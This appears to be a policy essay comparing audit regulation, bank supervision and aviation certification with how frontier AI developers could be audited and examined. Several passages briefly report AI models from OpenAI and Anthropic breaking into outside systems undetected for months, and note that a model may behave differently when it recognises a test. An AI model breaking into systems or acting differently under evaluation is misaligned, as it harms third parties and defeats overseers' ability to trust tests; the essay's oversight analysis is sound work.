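Some evidence points the other way. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), so the latest figure is low but not implausible. Smaller American firms, which have less political influence, improved too. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that the same board still found fault with 66% of the brokerage-firm audits it inspected in 2025. None of this rules out a general softening. Audit regulators in other countries have seen a rise in problems, according to Accounting Today's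 *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, though they inspect different audits in different ways.

Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps the draft findings secret. An AI regulator could avoid some of this trouble by inspecting a random sample of audits each year, using the same method every time, and publishing those results separately.

### A board with the same powers and new members

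The PCAOB was nearly abolished in 2025. The House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would have given the SEC a year to take over the board's work, according to NYSSCPA's *House Tax Bill Proposes Dismantling of PCAOB, Shifting Oversight to SEC*. The bill would also have ended the fees that public companies and brokers pay to fund the board, as Bramwell explained in *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate's Nonpartisan Referee*. The final law left the provision out.

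The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) keeps its powers under Sarbanes-Oxley but has less independence than Congress intended. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court let the board continue but struck down the rule that protected its members from dismissal, so the SEC can remove them at will. Since the start of President Trump's second term, the SEC has replaced all but one of the members and cut the board's budget and staff, according to a CLS Blue Sky Blog post.

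Enforcement has fallen as well. The board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported. The board had finalised most of the 2025 cases before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July.

In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed to drop a requirement, adopted only two years earlier, that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use the firms' own risk assessments when they choose what to inspect, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This might help inspectors find more of the risky audits, but they might also miss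 a risk that the firm itself had overlooked.

In November the PCAOB approved a plan to overhaul inspections and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs SEC approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Even if a legislature gave a similar body for AI strong statutory powers, the people exercising them could change how rigorously they inspect some years later.

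### Wirecard

The EU also reformed auditing after the 2008 financial crisis. It limited the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, made large companies change audit firms periodically, and strengthened public oversight of auditors. The new rules had applied for four years when Wirecard collapsed.

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the country's main share index in 2018. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in bank accounts in the Philippines, probably didn't exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, without asking the Singapore bank that was then supposed to hold much of the cash.

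Public oversight had not helped much. When journalists raised doubts about Wirecard in 2019, the German financial regulator banned investors for two months from betting against its shares and filed a criminal complaint against the reporters. The German audit regulator did not penalize EY until 2023, when it fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

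More independence alone would probably not have exposed the fraud, because EY needed a letter from a bank. AI auditors face a similar problem, since at the AAL-2 level of assurance they assume that the developer's records are genuine. When a claim matters enough, they should get evidence from someone else, for instance by asking a cloud provider how many chips the developer rented.

### Examiners who stay

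Bank supervisors assess whether a bank can survive, which its audited accounts don't establish. Teams of examiners from the Federal Reserve and other agencies each follow one of the largest American banks all year. Supervisors rate ordinary banks from 1 (best) to 5 on their capital, loan quality, management, earnings, access to cash, and exposure to market movements. They use a different scale for the holding companies of the largest banks.

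Banks are not allowed to publish these ratings. They are kept secret because news of a bad rating could make depositors rush to withdraw their money. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether supervisors are tolerating a badly run bank.

Examiners who find a problem usually send the bank a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. If the bank doesn't respond, its regulator may lower its rating, which can stop it from buying other companies, and then issue a formal order. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing and did not lift the restriction until 2025.

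### Stress tests as an updating requirement

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Federal Reserve to test whether large banks could withstand a severe recession, but doesn't specify the details of that recession. The Federal Reserve writes a new scenario every year. In 2024 it assumed 10% unemployment and a 40% fall in commercial property prices. In 2025 it kept the unemployment figure but reduced the fall in property prices to 30%. It uses its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose.

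For a large bank, the result changes what the law demands. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and regulators express it as a percentage of the bank's assets after adjusting those assets for risk. Leaving aside the extra amount that the very largest banks must hold, the rule is:

required capital = 4.5% + the larger of 2.5% and (fall in capital during the test + planned dividends).

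Suppose a bank's capital ratio starts at 12% and falls to 9% in the stress test, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5%. Its requirement is the 4.5% minimum plus 3% for the fall and 0.5% for the dividends, or 8%. If next year's scenario would push the ratio from 12% down to 8%, the requirement rises to 9% without a vote in Congress.

This is a working example of a requirement that is updated every year, with the regulator writing the test. The test can also become easier, because the Federal Reserve deliberately makes the imagined recession harsher when the economy is strong and milder when it is weak. ARI's rule against lowering a safety margin might not permit the milder test.

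Banks object to the secrecy, and in December 2024 several trade groups sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it had to let the public comment on its models and scenarios. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to let the public comment on both. Banks would then know better what to expect, but they could also arrange their investments to suit the Fed's models. The trade-off is worse for AI, since a developer can train an AI model on published test questions. A regulator might publish its methods and last year's questions but keep this year's questions secret.

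A yearly stress-test scenario can also cover the wrong risk. In 2022 and 2023, the main scenarios assumed that short-term interest rates would stay near zero or fall back there, but the next big bank to fail got into trouble because rates had risen.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups, and its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion. They were set to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank.

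Supervision of Silicon Valley Bank had not kept up with the bank's growth, and it would not have faced the Federal Reserve's stress test until 2024. But its examiners knew something was wrong. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. In late 2021 examiners raised six problems with its plans for finding cash in an emergency, but still rated that part of the business satisfactory. In 2022 they downgraded its rating for management and started work on an enforcement agreement, which they hadn't finished when the bank collapsed.

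In 2022 the bank's own model showed that the bank was exceeding its internal limits on interest-rate risk. Managers changed the model's assumptions, which made the risk look smaller, and left the investments mostly unchanged. A developer whose AI system crosses a danger threshold would be similarly tempted to revise the test.

Barr's review mostly blamed the bank's managers but also criticised the supervisors for being slow. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The review linked this to a 2018 law that relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks and to a change in attitude at the Federal Reserve. That explanation is easier to dispute than the open findings. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, disputed it and objected that a single board member had overseen the review.

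KPMG approved Silicon Valley Bank's accounts two weeks before the bank failed. The bank had lost about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its $16 billion of shareholders' equity. Accounting standards allowed it to leave those losses out of its profits and disclose them in the notes. In AI terms, the bank could pass a compliance audit even though the standard was inadequate for judging its safety.

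AI examiners should attach a deadline to every serious finding and decide beforehand what happens if the developer misses it. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in about two years while its supervisors gathered evidence for their case. A frontier developer might train several new models in that time.

### Do inspections change behaviour?

The clearest evidence comes from outside finance. California's workplace safety regulator chose some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which allowed a fair comparison. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 eligible workplaces that weren't chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

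More inspections don't always help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) describes an experiment in which the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat greatly increased inspections at a random half of 960 factories. Inspectors found more violations, but average pollution hardly fell. The regulator had already been concentrating on the worst polluters, so most of the extra visits went to factories where it had less to gain.

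Researchers studying audits have had to rely on differences between countries. Some countries let PCAOB inspectors visit local firms that audit companies listed in the United States, and others refused. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to report material weaknesses and to warn that a client might go out of business. This suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors stricter, although the countries probably differed in other ways too.

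Audits of internal controls are expensive for small companies. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below the size at which the control requirements first applied. Audit fees roughly doubled for companies above the threshold, and their managers reported profits more cautiously, but the rules reduced the market value of small companies overall. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that companies later exempted from the auditor's check on controls saved $388 million in fees, but that those that failed to disclose weak controls lost $719 million in future earnings. Both results can be right, because a rule can cost most companies money and still catch a few expensive problems.

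Closer supervision also seems to make banks less risky. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from examiners, with banks of similar size that are not among the largest in their own districts. The banks that got extra attention made safer loans and had steadier earnings, and they did not grow more slowly.

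A bank's rating also depends on who examines it. State and federal examiners alternate at many American banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks nearly twice as often as state examiners did.

Together, these studies suggest that inspections can reduce problems that are common enough to count, such as injuries and weak controls, especially if inspectors go where the problems are. None measures whether inspections prevent once-in-a-generation disasters, which most frontier AI laws are meant to do.

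### How much carries over to AI

Brundage and colleagues point out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts do, and they want a similar "auditor of auditors". Several parts of the financial systems would need little change to work for AI. A legislature could ban auditors from auditing safeguards they designed, and make the lead auditor step aside after a few years. Inspectors could reopen a sample of finished AI audits and check whether the evidence supported the conclusions. Standing examiners make even more sense at an AI developer than at a bank, because the developer's systems change faster.

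The opinion at the end of a financial audit is much harder to copy. A financial auditor can add a $4 million error in Brazil to a $7 million error in Canada and compare the total with a $10 million limit. Nobody knows how to add an unmonitored AI agent to a missed hacking test, so an AI auditor can't say in the same way whether the errors are material overall.

Banks also have long records of losses. The Federal Reserve can estimate what 10% unemployment would do to credit card debts because it has data from past recessions. No such record links a safeguard that stops 91% of hacking attempts to the chance of a catastrophe. Accountants work from detailed standards that apply to every company, while an AI auditor in Illinois will mostly check a framework the developer wrote.

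Supporters of AI audits can reply that accounting didn't start with settled standards either. Parliament required British companies to appoint auditors in 1844, generations before the country had formal accounting standards. American auditors adopted some of their basic checks after a scandal. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of its assets, including warehouses full of stock that didn't exist. Its auditors had not gone to look for the stock, because their profession didn't require it. The following year the profession told auditors to observe stocktaking and to contact customers who supposedly owed money.

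The history of financial auditing is a good argument against waiting for perfect standards, since people often discover which checks they need by doing audits. But accountants could measure in pounds and dollars from the beginning, and the scandals they learned from cost investors money. Learning from scandals is a much worse plan for AI if a failure could kill thousands of people.

An AI auditor can still begin with statements that don't depend on a common unit or a record of losses. It could, for example, certify that monitoring covered 98% of a company's training runs last quarter, list the runs that weren't monitored, and decline to give an opinion on whether the company is safe.

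## What does aviation oversight show?

Aviation regulators judge whether aircraft are safe. Before an American airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, must find that the design meets its rules and has no feature that makes it unsafe. The FAA can also ground every aircraft of that type later. Brundage and colleagues point out that commercial flying has an exceptional safety record compared with other transport. Yet the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

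### From the drawing board to daily service

A manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, which approves the design. It must show through calculations, ground tests and flight tests how the aircraft meets each rule. The federal regulation *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (eCFR) lets the FAA accept a shortfall on a rule if something else provides an equivalent level of safety. But the agency must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, so a design can meet every specific requirement and still fail. In the terms used for AI, the FAA has to judge adequacy as well as compliance. The FAA estimates that certifying a new type takes five to nine years, and certifying a changed version of an existing type takes three to five.

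The manufacturer needs a production certificate to build copies of the design. The FAA audits the manufacturer's quality system before issuing one, according to the agency's *Production Certificates*. That system must cover 15 elements, including the control of tools, documents and suppliers.

Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. AI auditors at the lowest assurance level usually have no such confirmation.

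Supervision continues once the aircraft is flying. A manufacturer has 24 hours to tell the FAA after it determines that a defect has caused one of 13 kinds of event, such as a fire or an engine failure. It must also report a defect in a product that has left its factory if the defect could cause such an event. The AI laws in California and Illinois mostly require a developer to report only after death or injury.

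### Old rules and new machines

If an aircraft has a novel or unusual feature that the FAA's rules don't adequately cover, the agency writes "special conditions" for that design. These must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules.

In 2007 the FAA wrote special conditions for the large lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787, because its existing rules were written for older kinds of battery. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened twice in nine days, before the fleet had flown a total of 100,000 hours. The FAA grounded the 787 until Boeing redesigned the battery system.

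The special conditions let the FAA ask about the right danger years before the fires, but they couldn't ensure that Boeing's estimate was correct. An AI regulator with a similar power could set conditions for one model, such as the first to work unsupervised for weeks, without rewriting the requirements for every developer. This power would have the same problem as ARI's rule against reducing the safety margin, because somebody has to judge what counts as equivalent.

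In 2016, the FAA rewrote Part 23, its rules for small aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats. The old version generally required a single-engine aeroplane to recover from a one-turn spin within one more turn. But many fatal spins begin too close to the ground for any recovery, so passing the test did little for those pilots. The new version instead requires that the aeroplane not tend to leave controlled flight inadvertently, and manufacturers can meet that requirement in different ways.

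A manufacturer still has to use a method of proof that the FAA accepts. Many of these methods come from ASTM International, a private standards body. The FAA accepted its first batch of ASTM standards for the new rules in 2018, some only with changes. Specialists can therefore improve the methods without reopening the regulation, while a public agency keeps the final decision. This arrangement also fits the constitutional limits on private rule-making. Congress told the FAA in 2013 to finish rewriting the rules by the end of 2015, but the new rules did not take effect until August 2017.

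New rules don't automatically apply to old aircraft. A manufacturer generally has to meet the standards in force on the day it applies for approval, and a changed version of an old design may be allowed to meet some older standards instead. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition in aircraft that are already flying, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders owners to inspect or repair them by a deadline. The agency usually invites comments first, but in an emergency it can act at once.

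In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded about 171 aircraft until their operators had inspected each one, which took four to eight hours per aircraft, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024).

A similar order could work even faster for an AI model that runs only on its developer's computers, since the developer can change every customer's version within hours. It would hardly work for a model with downloadable weights, because nobody has a list of the people who hold copies, as there is for registered aircraft.

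### Finding problems before and after an accident

A safety management system is a company's formal process for identifying hazards, estimating their risk and reducing it to an acceptable level before an accident happens. It resembles an AI developer's safety framework, except that the FAA reviews the manufacturer's plan. A 2024 rule gives existing aircraft manufacturers until May 2027 to adopt a safety management system. Boeing had already promised one in a 2015 settlement. Nine years later, the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) that the FAA still had not assessed whether Boeing's system worked.

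Managers can't assess hazards that employees are afraid to mention. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to share such warnings. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. NASA can't punish anyone. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

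Manufacturers, too, can avoid penalties if they promptly disclose an inadvertent violation and fix its cause. Boeing disclosed about 63% of its nearly 1,100 violation cases from fiscal years 2021 to 2023, and the FAA opened the rest. A regulator that punished every disclosure would probably hear about far fewer problems. But a company could use disclosure to escape penalties for a problem it never properly fixes, so the regulator has to watch for repeat violations.

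The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but doesn't write aviation rules or certify aircraft, so it can criticise the FAA without having to defend its own earlier decisions. It can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. Frontier AI has no equivalent investigator, and most of what the public knows about the break-ins by AI models in 2026 comes from the companies that built the models.

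### Auditing governments instead of airlines

Passengers on foreign airlines depend on foreign regulators, so the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, audits governments. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors, and working systems for licensing pilots, overseeing airlines and investigating accidents.

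ICAO turns the answers into a score for "effective implementation":

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

If 600 questions apply to a country and auditors find 450 of the answers satisfactory, the country scores 75%. Every question counts equally, so a country could score well while failing on something vital. ICAO therefore issues a separate warning, called a significant safety concern, when a government lets an airline or other operator work without meeting minimum international standards.

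ICAO can't ground an airline, but other governments can act on what it finds. When its auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's oversight in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines.

An AI version of these audits could check whether national regulators had enough staff and legal power without foreign inspectors seeing a model's weights. Governments might accept that more easily than inspections of their companies. But a good score shows only that a country has the staff and legal power for oversight, not that it oversees companies well. The United States scored around 90% in a 2007 audit, and ten years later the FAA certified the 737 MAX with a flawed flight-control system that contributed to two fatal crashes.

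### What Boeing's staff knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The MAX was the twelfth variation on an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

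The FAA spent about five years certifying the MAX, but it delegated part of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The FAA defends delegation as a way to draw on more expertise, and says it has never let companies "self-certify their aircraft". Brundage and colleagues, however, write that Boeing self-certified 96% of the MAX's parts. Even a much lower share could have been dangerous if it included MCAS and the employees didn't tell the FAA what they knew about it.

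The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reconstructs what happened. Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, so its language about blame is partisan in places, but it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. They show how often somebody at Boeing raised the right question:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.
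- In June 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An employee who represented the FAA agreed.
- In 2015, another such representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. Boeing kept the single sensor.
- In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.
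- In June 2016, after a test flight, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues discounted them.

The FAA officials who approved the change to the manual didn't know about the more powerful MCAS until after the first crash. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result.

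In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA also made mistakes. Its offices communicated poorly with one another, and its managers sometimes overruled their own engineers in the company's favor on other Boeing designs.

### How one assumption got through the safety analysis

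FAA guidance on airliners bases the acceptable rate of a failure on the harm it could do. A catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault should be able to cause one. A "major" failure, which the crew can manage with extra work, may happen up to once in 100,000 hours. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would correct it quickly.

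Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 hours. A system that relies on that sensor just meets the standard for a major failure. If the failure is really catastrophic, the same system is 10,000 times too risky. Now suppose the system acts only when two independent sensors agree. The chance of both being wrong in the same hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or once in 10 billion hours, which meets even the strict standard.

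An auditor who checked only Boeing's arithmetic could have approved the single-sensor design, because the mistake was in the assumption about pilots. Boeing already had a simulator result that contradicted that assumption.

### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the system pushing the nose down. They landed safely, but the captain left this step out of the maintenance log.

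A different crew flew the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the problem. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight out of Addis Ababa, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

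Both airlines faced allegations of poor maintenance or record-keeping. Investigators rejected a Lion Air mechanic's photographs of a sensor repair because they showed a different aircraft. Better maintenance might have prevented the first crash, but the design would still have let one bad sensor trigger software that took control of the aircraft from pilots who didn't know the software existed.

Davis and colleagues describe the crashes as failures of system integration, because Boeing updated the software without adequate review and the pilots had not been trained to handle its errors. The FAA approved the aircraft even though its staff had flown test flights with MCAS.

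Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate. If Boeing and the FAA were right, a compliance audit would have been little help.

### The 2020 reforms and the 2024 audit

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It restricted the delegation of safety-critical decisions, required manufacturers to disclose more about systems such as MCAS, and strengthened protections for their employees who report safety problems. It also required the FAA to convene experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. The 24 experts made 53 recommendations in February 2024, a month after the exit panel, which was missing the four bolts meant to hold it in place, blew out over Oregon.

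The FAA sent about 35 people to audit 737 production for six weeks. It gave Boeing about 48 hours' notice instead of the usual one to two weeks, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024) reported that Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, or 37%, and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems failed seven of 13.

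These audits were not a random sample, and a failure didn't necessarily mean an aircraft was unsafe. But the FAA's administrator said the problems went beyond "paperwork issues". The agency alleged 97 violations by Boeing and recorded 23 examples of employees who failed to follow procedures or lacked the skills for their work. In a Boeing survey that May, only 47% of respondents agreed that schedule pressure didn't cause their team to lower its standards.

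Before this, the FAA had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its own policy required 54. The DOT Office of Inspector General found several reasons why the audits achieved so little.

FAA inspectors at Boeing largely chose what to examine, and tended to pick processes they already knew. They rarely came outside the first shift on weekdays, so they missed work that Boeing did only at night or at weekends. The audit database recorded a process only if the inspector found a violation, so nobody could tell which processes the FAA had never checked. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, so 300 audits would have reached about 4% of them even if each had covered a different one.

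Inspectors also treated repeated problems as isolated ones. They found 107 violations in inspection and testing at the 737 factory over three years and classified three as systemic. For an isolated violation, Boeing could correct the immediate fault without looking for its root cause.

FAA inspectors could have asked for records of the early checks on Boeing's 787. A manufacturer is supposed to inspect one of the first parts from a new production line against every requirement in the design, and to repeat the inspection until a part passes. Only one of seven 787 fuselage sections had a record of passing, and it was also the only one with no reported manufacturing errors. One supplier first did this inspection on the 534th section it built. Seven sections are too few to prove that the inspections prevent errors, but the missing records would have been an easy warning to spot, and the FAA didn't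 require its inspectors to check for them.

Counting audits would therefore be a poor way to judge an AI regulator. Examiners should record everything they check, including what passes, and some of their visits should be unannounced. If they conclude that a repeated problem isn't systemic, they should have to explain why.

The FAA's strongest response to Boeing was to limit production to 38 MAX aircraft a month, a cap it raised to 42 only in October 2025. In 2019 it had also taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. The inspector general warned that the FAA had no criteria for returning this authority. In September 2025 the agency let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, in alternate weeks.

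### How far the comparison holds

An aircraft design stays much the same for years, and a large enough change requires a new type certificate. At the pace of OpenAI's releases in 2026, a model would be obsolete by the time a regulator finished a five-year approval. But aviation oversight failed where its task was most like overseeing AI. Boeing's fatal mistake involved software that it changed late in development, with little review of how the change affected the whole aircraft.

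Aviation failures are also hard to miss, because a crash leaves wreckage, flight recorders and victims. An AI model could plant a weakness in someone's code or help a criminal without any visible sign for months. Anthropic took about three months to notice a break-in by one of its models. Investigators can do little until someone knows that an incident has happened.

Engineers also know much about an aircraft's physical limits. They test a wing to one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. Nobody can specify the most demanding conditions an AI model will face, because its users may give it new tools or a task that no tester imagined. The calculation for two sensors is also hard to apply to an AI model, because its safeguards may not fail independently.

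Commercial incentives also differ. Brundage and colleagues observe that airlines need passengers to feel safe, so the industry's interests largely match the public's. But an AI-assisted cyberattack may harm people who were never the AI developer's customers, and the developer's customers may have little reason to leave.

But aviation began with much of the same ignorance. The British-built Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked. Engineers had badly underestimated how quickly repeated pressurisation would weaken the metal. In 1958, two years after a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people, the US Congress created the agency that became the FAA.

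Like the early history of accounting, this is a good reason not to wait for mature science before overseeing AI. It gives less reason to expect that science to come quickly. The metal in the tank cracked as it had in flight, whereas an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. For now, AI regulators could more easily copy the parts of aviation oversight that don't depend on known limits, such as near-miss reports, independent investigators and orders to fix a fault in every copy. Certifying a model as safe would be much harder to justify.

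The table compares the four systems, mainly as they work in the United States.

| | Company accounts | Banks | Aviation | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object measured | Whether the accounts contain material errors | Capital, loans, management and access to cash | The design, the factory and each aircraft | Mostly what individual models can do; reviews of whole companies are just beginning |
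| Standard-setter | Accounting and auditing boards | Congress and bank regulators | The FAA, including industry standards it accepts | Mostly developers; in Europe, EU law and a code of practice |
| Auditor | A private firm, which a public board inspects | Government examiners | FAA inspectors, and company staff acting for the FAA | Government testers and private evaluators; private auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
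| Payer | The audited company | Mostly banks, through fees and insurance premiums | Taxpayers and passengers; manufacturers pay their own delegated staff | Governments, donors or the developer |
| Frequency | Every year | All year at the largest banks; every 12 to 18 months at most others | Before approval and after major changes; several factory audits a year | Usually around a major release; every year in Illinois from 2028 |
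| Means of updating | New accounting and auditing standards | New rules and a yearly stress-test scenario | Special conditions, newly accepted standards and airworthiness directives | Developers' own revisions; reviews of the EU code |
| Power to stop | The auditor can refuse a clean opinion; the SEC can suspend trading | Regulators can limit growth or close a bank | The FAA can refuse approval, limit production or ground a fleet | The European Commission can order a model's withdrawal; no general US power |
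| Known failure | Enron and Wirecard | Silicon Valley Bank | The 737 MAX | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems |

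## Should government examiners or private firms do the audits?

Boeing paid the employees who represented the FAA on the 737 MAX. Auditors of AI developers will also depend on someone for pay, access and future work. Government examiners could do all the audits, licensed private firms could, or the two could share the work.

### The case for government examiners

If a company stops answering questions, a private auditor can complain or resign, but a government examiner can issue a subpoena or ask a judge for a warrant. The company also doesn't pay the examiner and can't replace the examiner with a more agreeable one the next year.

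Examiners with security clearances can also use information that a company may never see. Intelligence agencies may know which foreign hackers are trying to steal model weights, and how, so a cleared examiner can check a company's defences against the methods those hackers use. When examiners test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, the correct answers are secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's warheads, has tested Claude models in a classified setting since 2024.

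But governments have their own interests. An administration may be buying a developer's models while it examines them, and may want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Officials can also be too strict. Hyperdimensional argued in June 2026 that officials had no standard for judging when a powerful model was safe enough, so they would refuse every request for a general release. At the time, OpenAI was reportedly limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

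Another weakness is that the ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, far less than an experienced researcher can earn at a frontier developer. Congress could fix this. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the bill would let CAISI pay critical technical experts more than the scale allows.

### The case for licensed private firms

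Private firms can offer market salaries, buy computing power quickly and reorganise without waiting for a change in procurement rules. Hyperdimensional adds that AI auditors will have to invent many of their methods, such as software that audits a company continuously, and that government agencies aren't known for this kind of invention. A private body with no ties to the White House might also win acceptance more easily in Europe. One firm could specialise in biology and another in automated AI research. Besides the coming job at OpenAI, the essay's author disclosed an affiliation with Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of private auditing.

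*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would put a version of this into law. A firm applying for a licence would give CAISI a plan listing its tests and methods and explaining how it would keep them up to date. CAISI would have to revoke the licence if it found that new technology had made the methods obsolete. Every large developer would retain a licensed firm, which would report twice a year. If the firm learned something that invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have to tell CAISI within seven days.

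Competition among audit firms may produce better methods, but this draft lets the developer choose its auditor. Suppose CAISI licenses one firm that attacks a model's safeguards for three weeks and another that stops after three days. A developer in a hurry would rather hire the second. CAISI would have approved both firms' plans, which limits how weak the easier audit could be, but developers would still have a reason to choose it. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

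### ARI's three phases

ARI would start with government examiners and bring in private firms only once enough of them could do the work:

1. Government examiners do every audit.
2. Government examiners and one accredited private firm, which the developer chooses, both examine each area of risk.
3. Two private firms examine each area. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

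Only compliance audits would move through these phases. Each area would move separately, once a designated official such as the Commerce Secretary had certified that enough accredited firms existed. Hacking audits could reach the third phase while biology audits stayed in the first. In every phase the government would still conduct some examinations, so that its staff kept the skill to reproduce a private firm's work. If two audits of the same developer differed markedly, the regulator would investigate.

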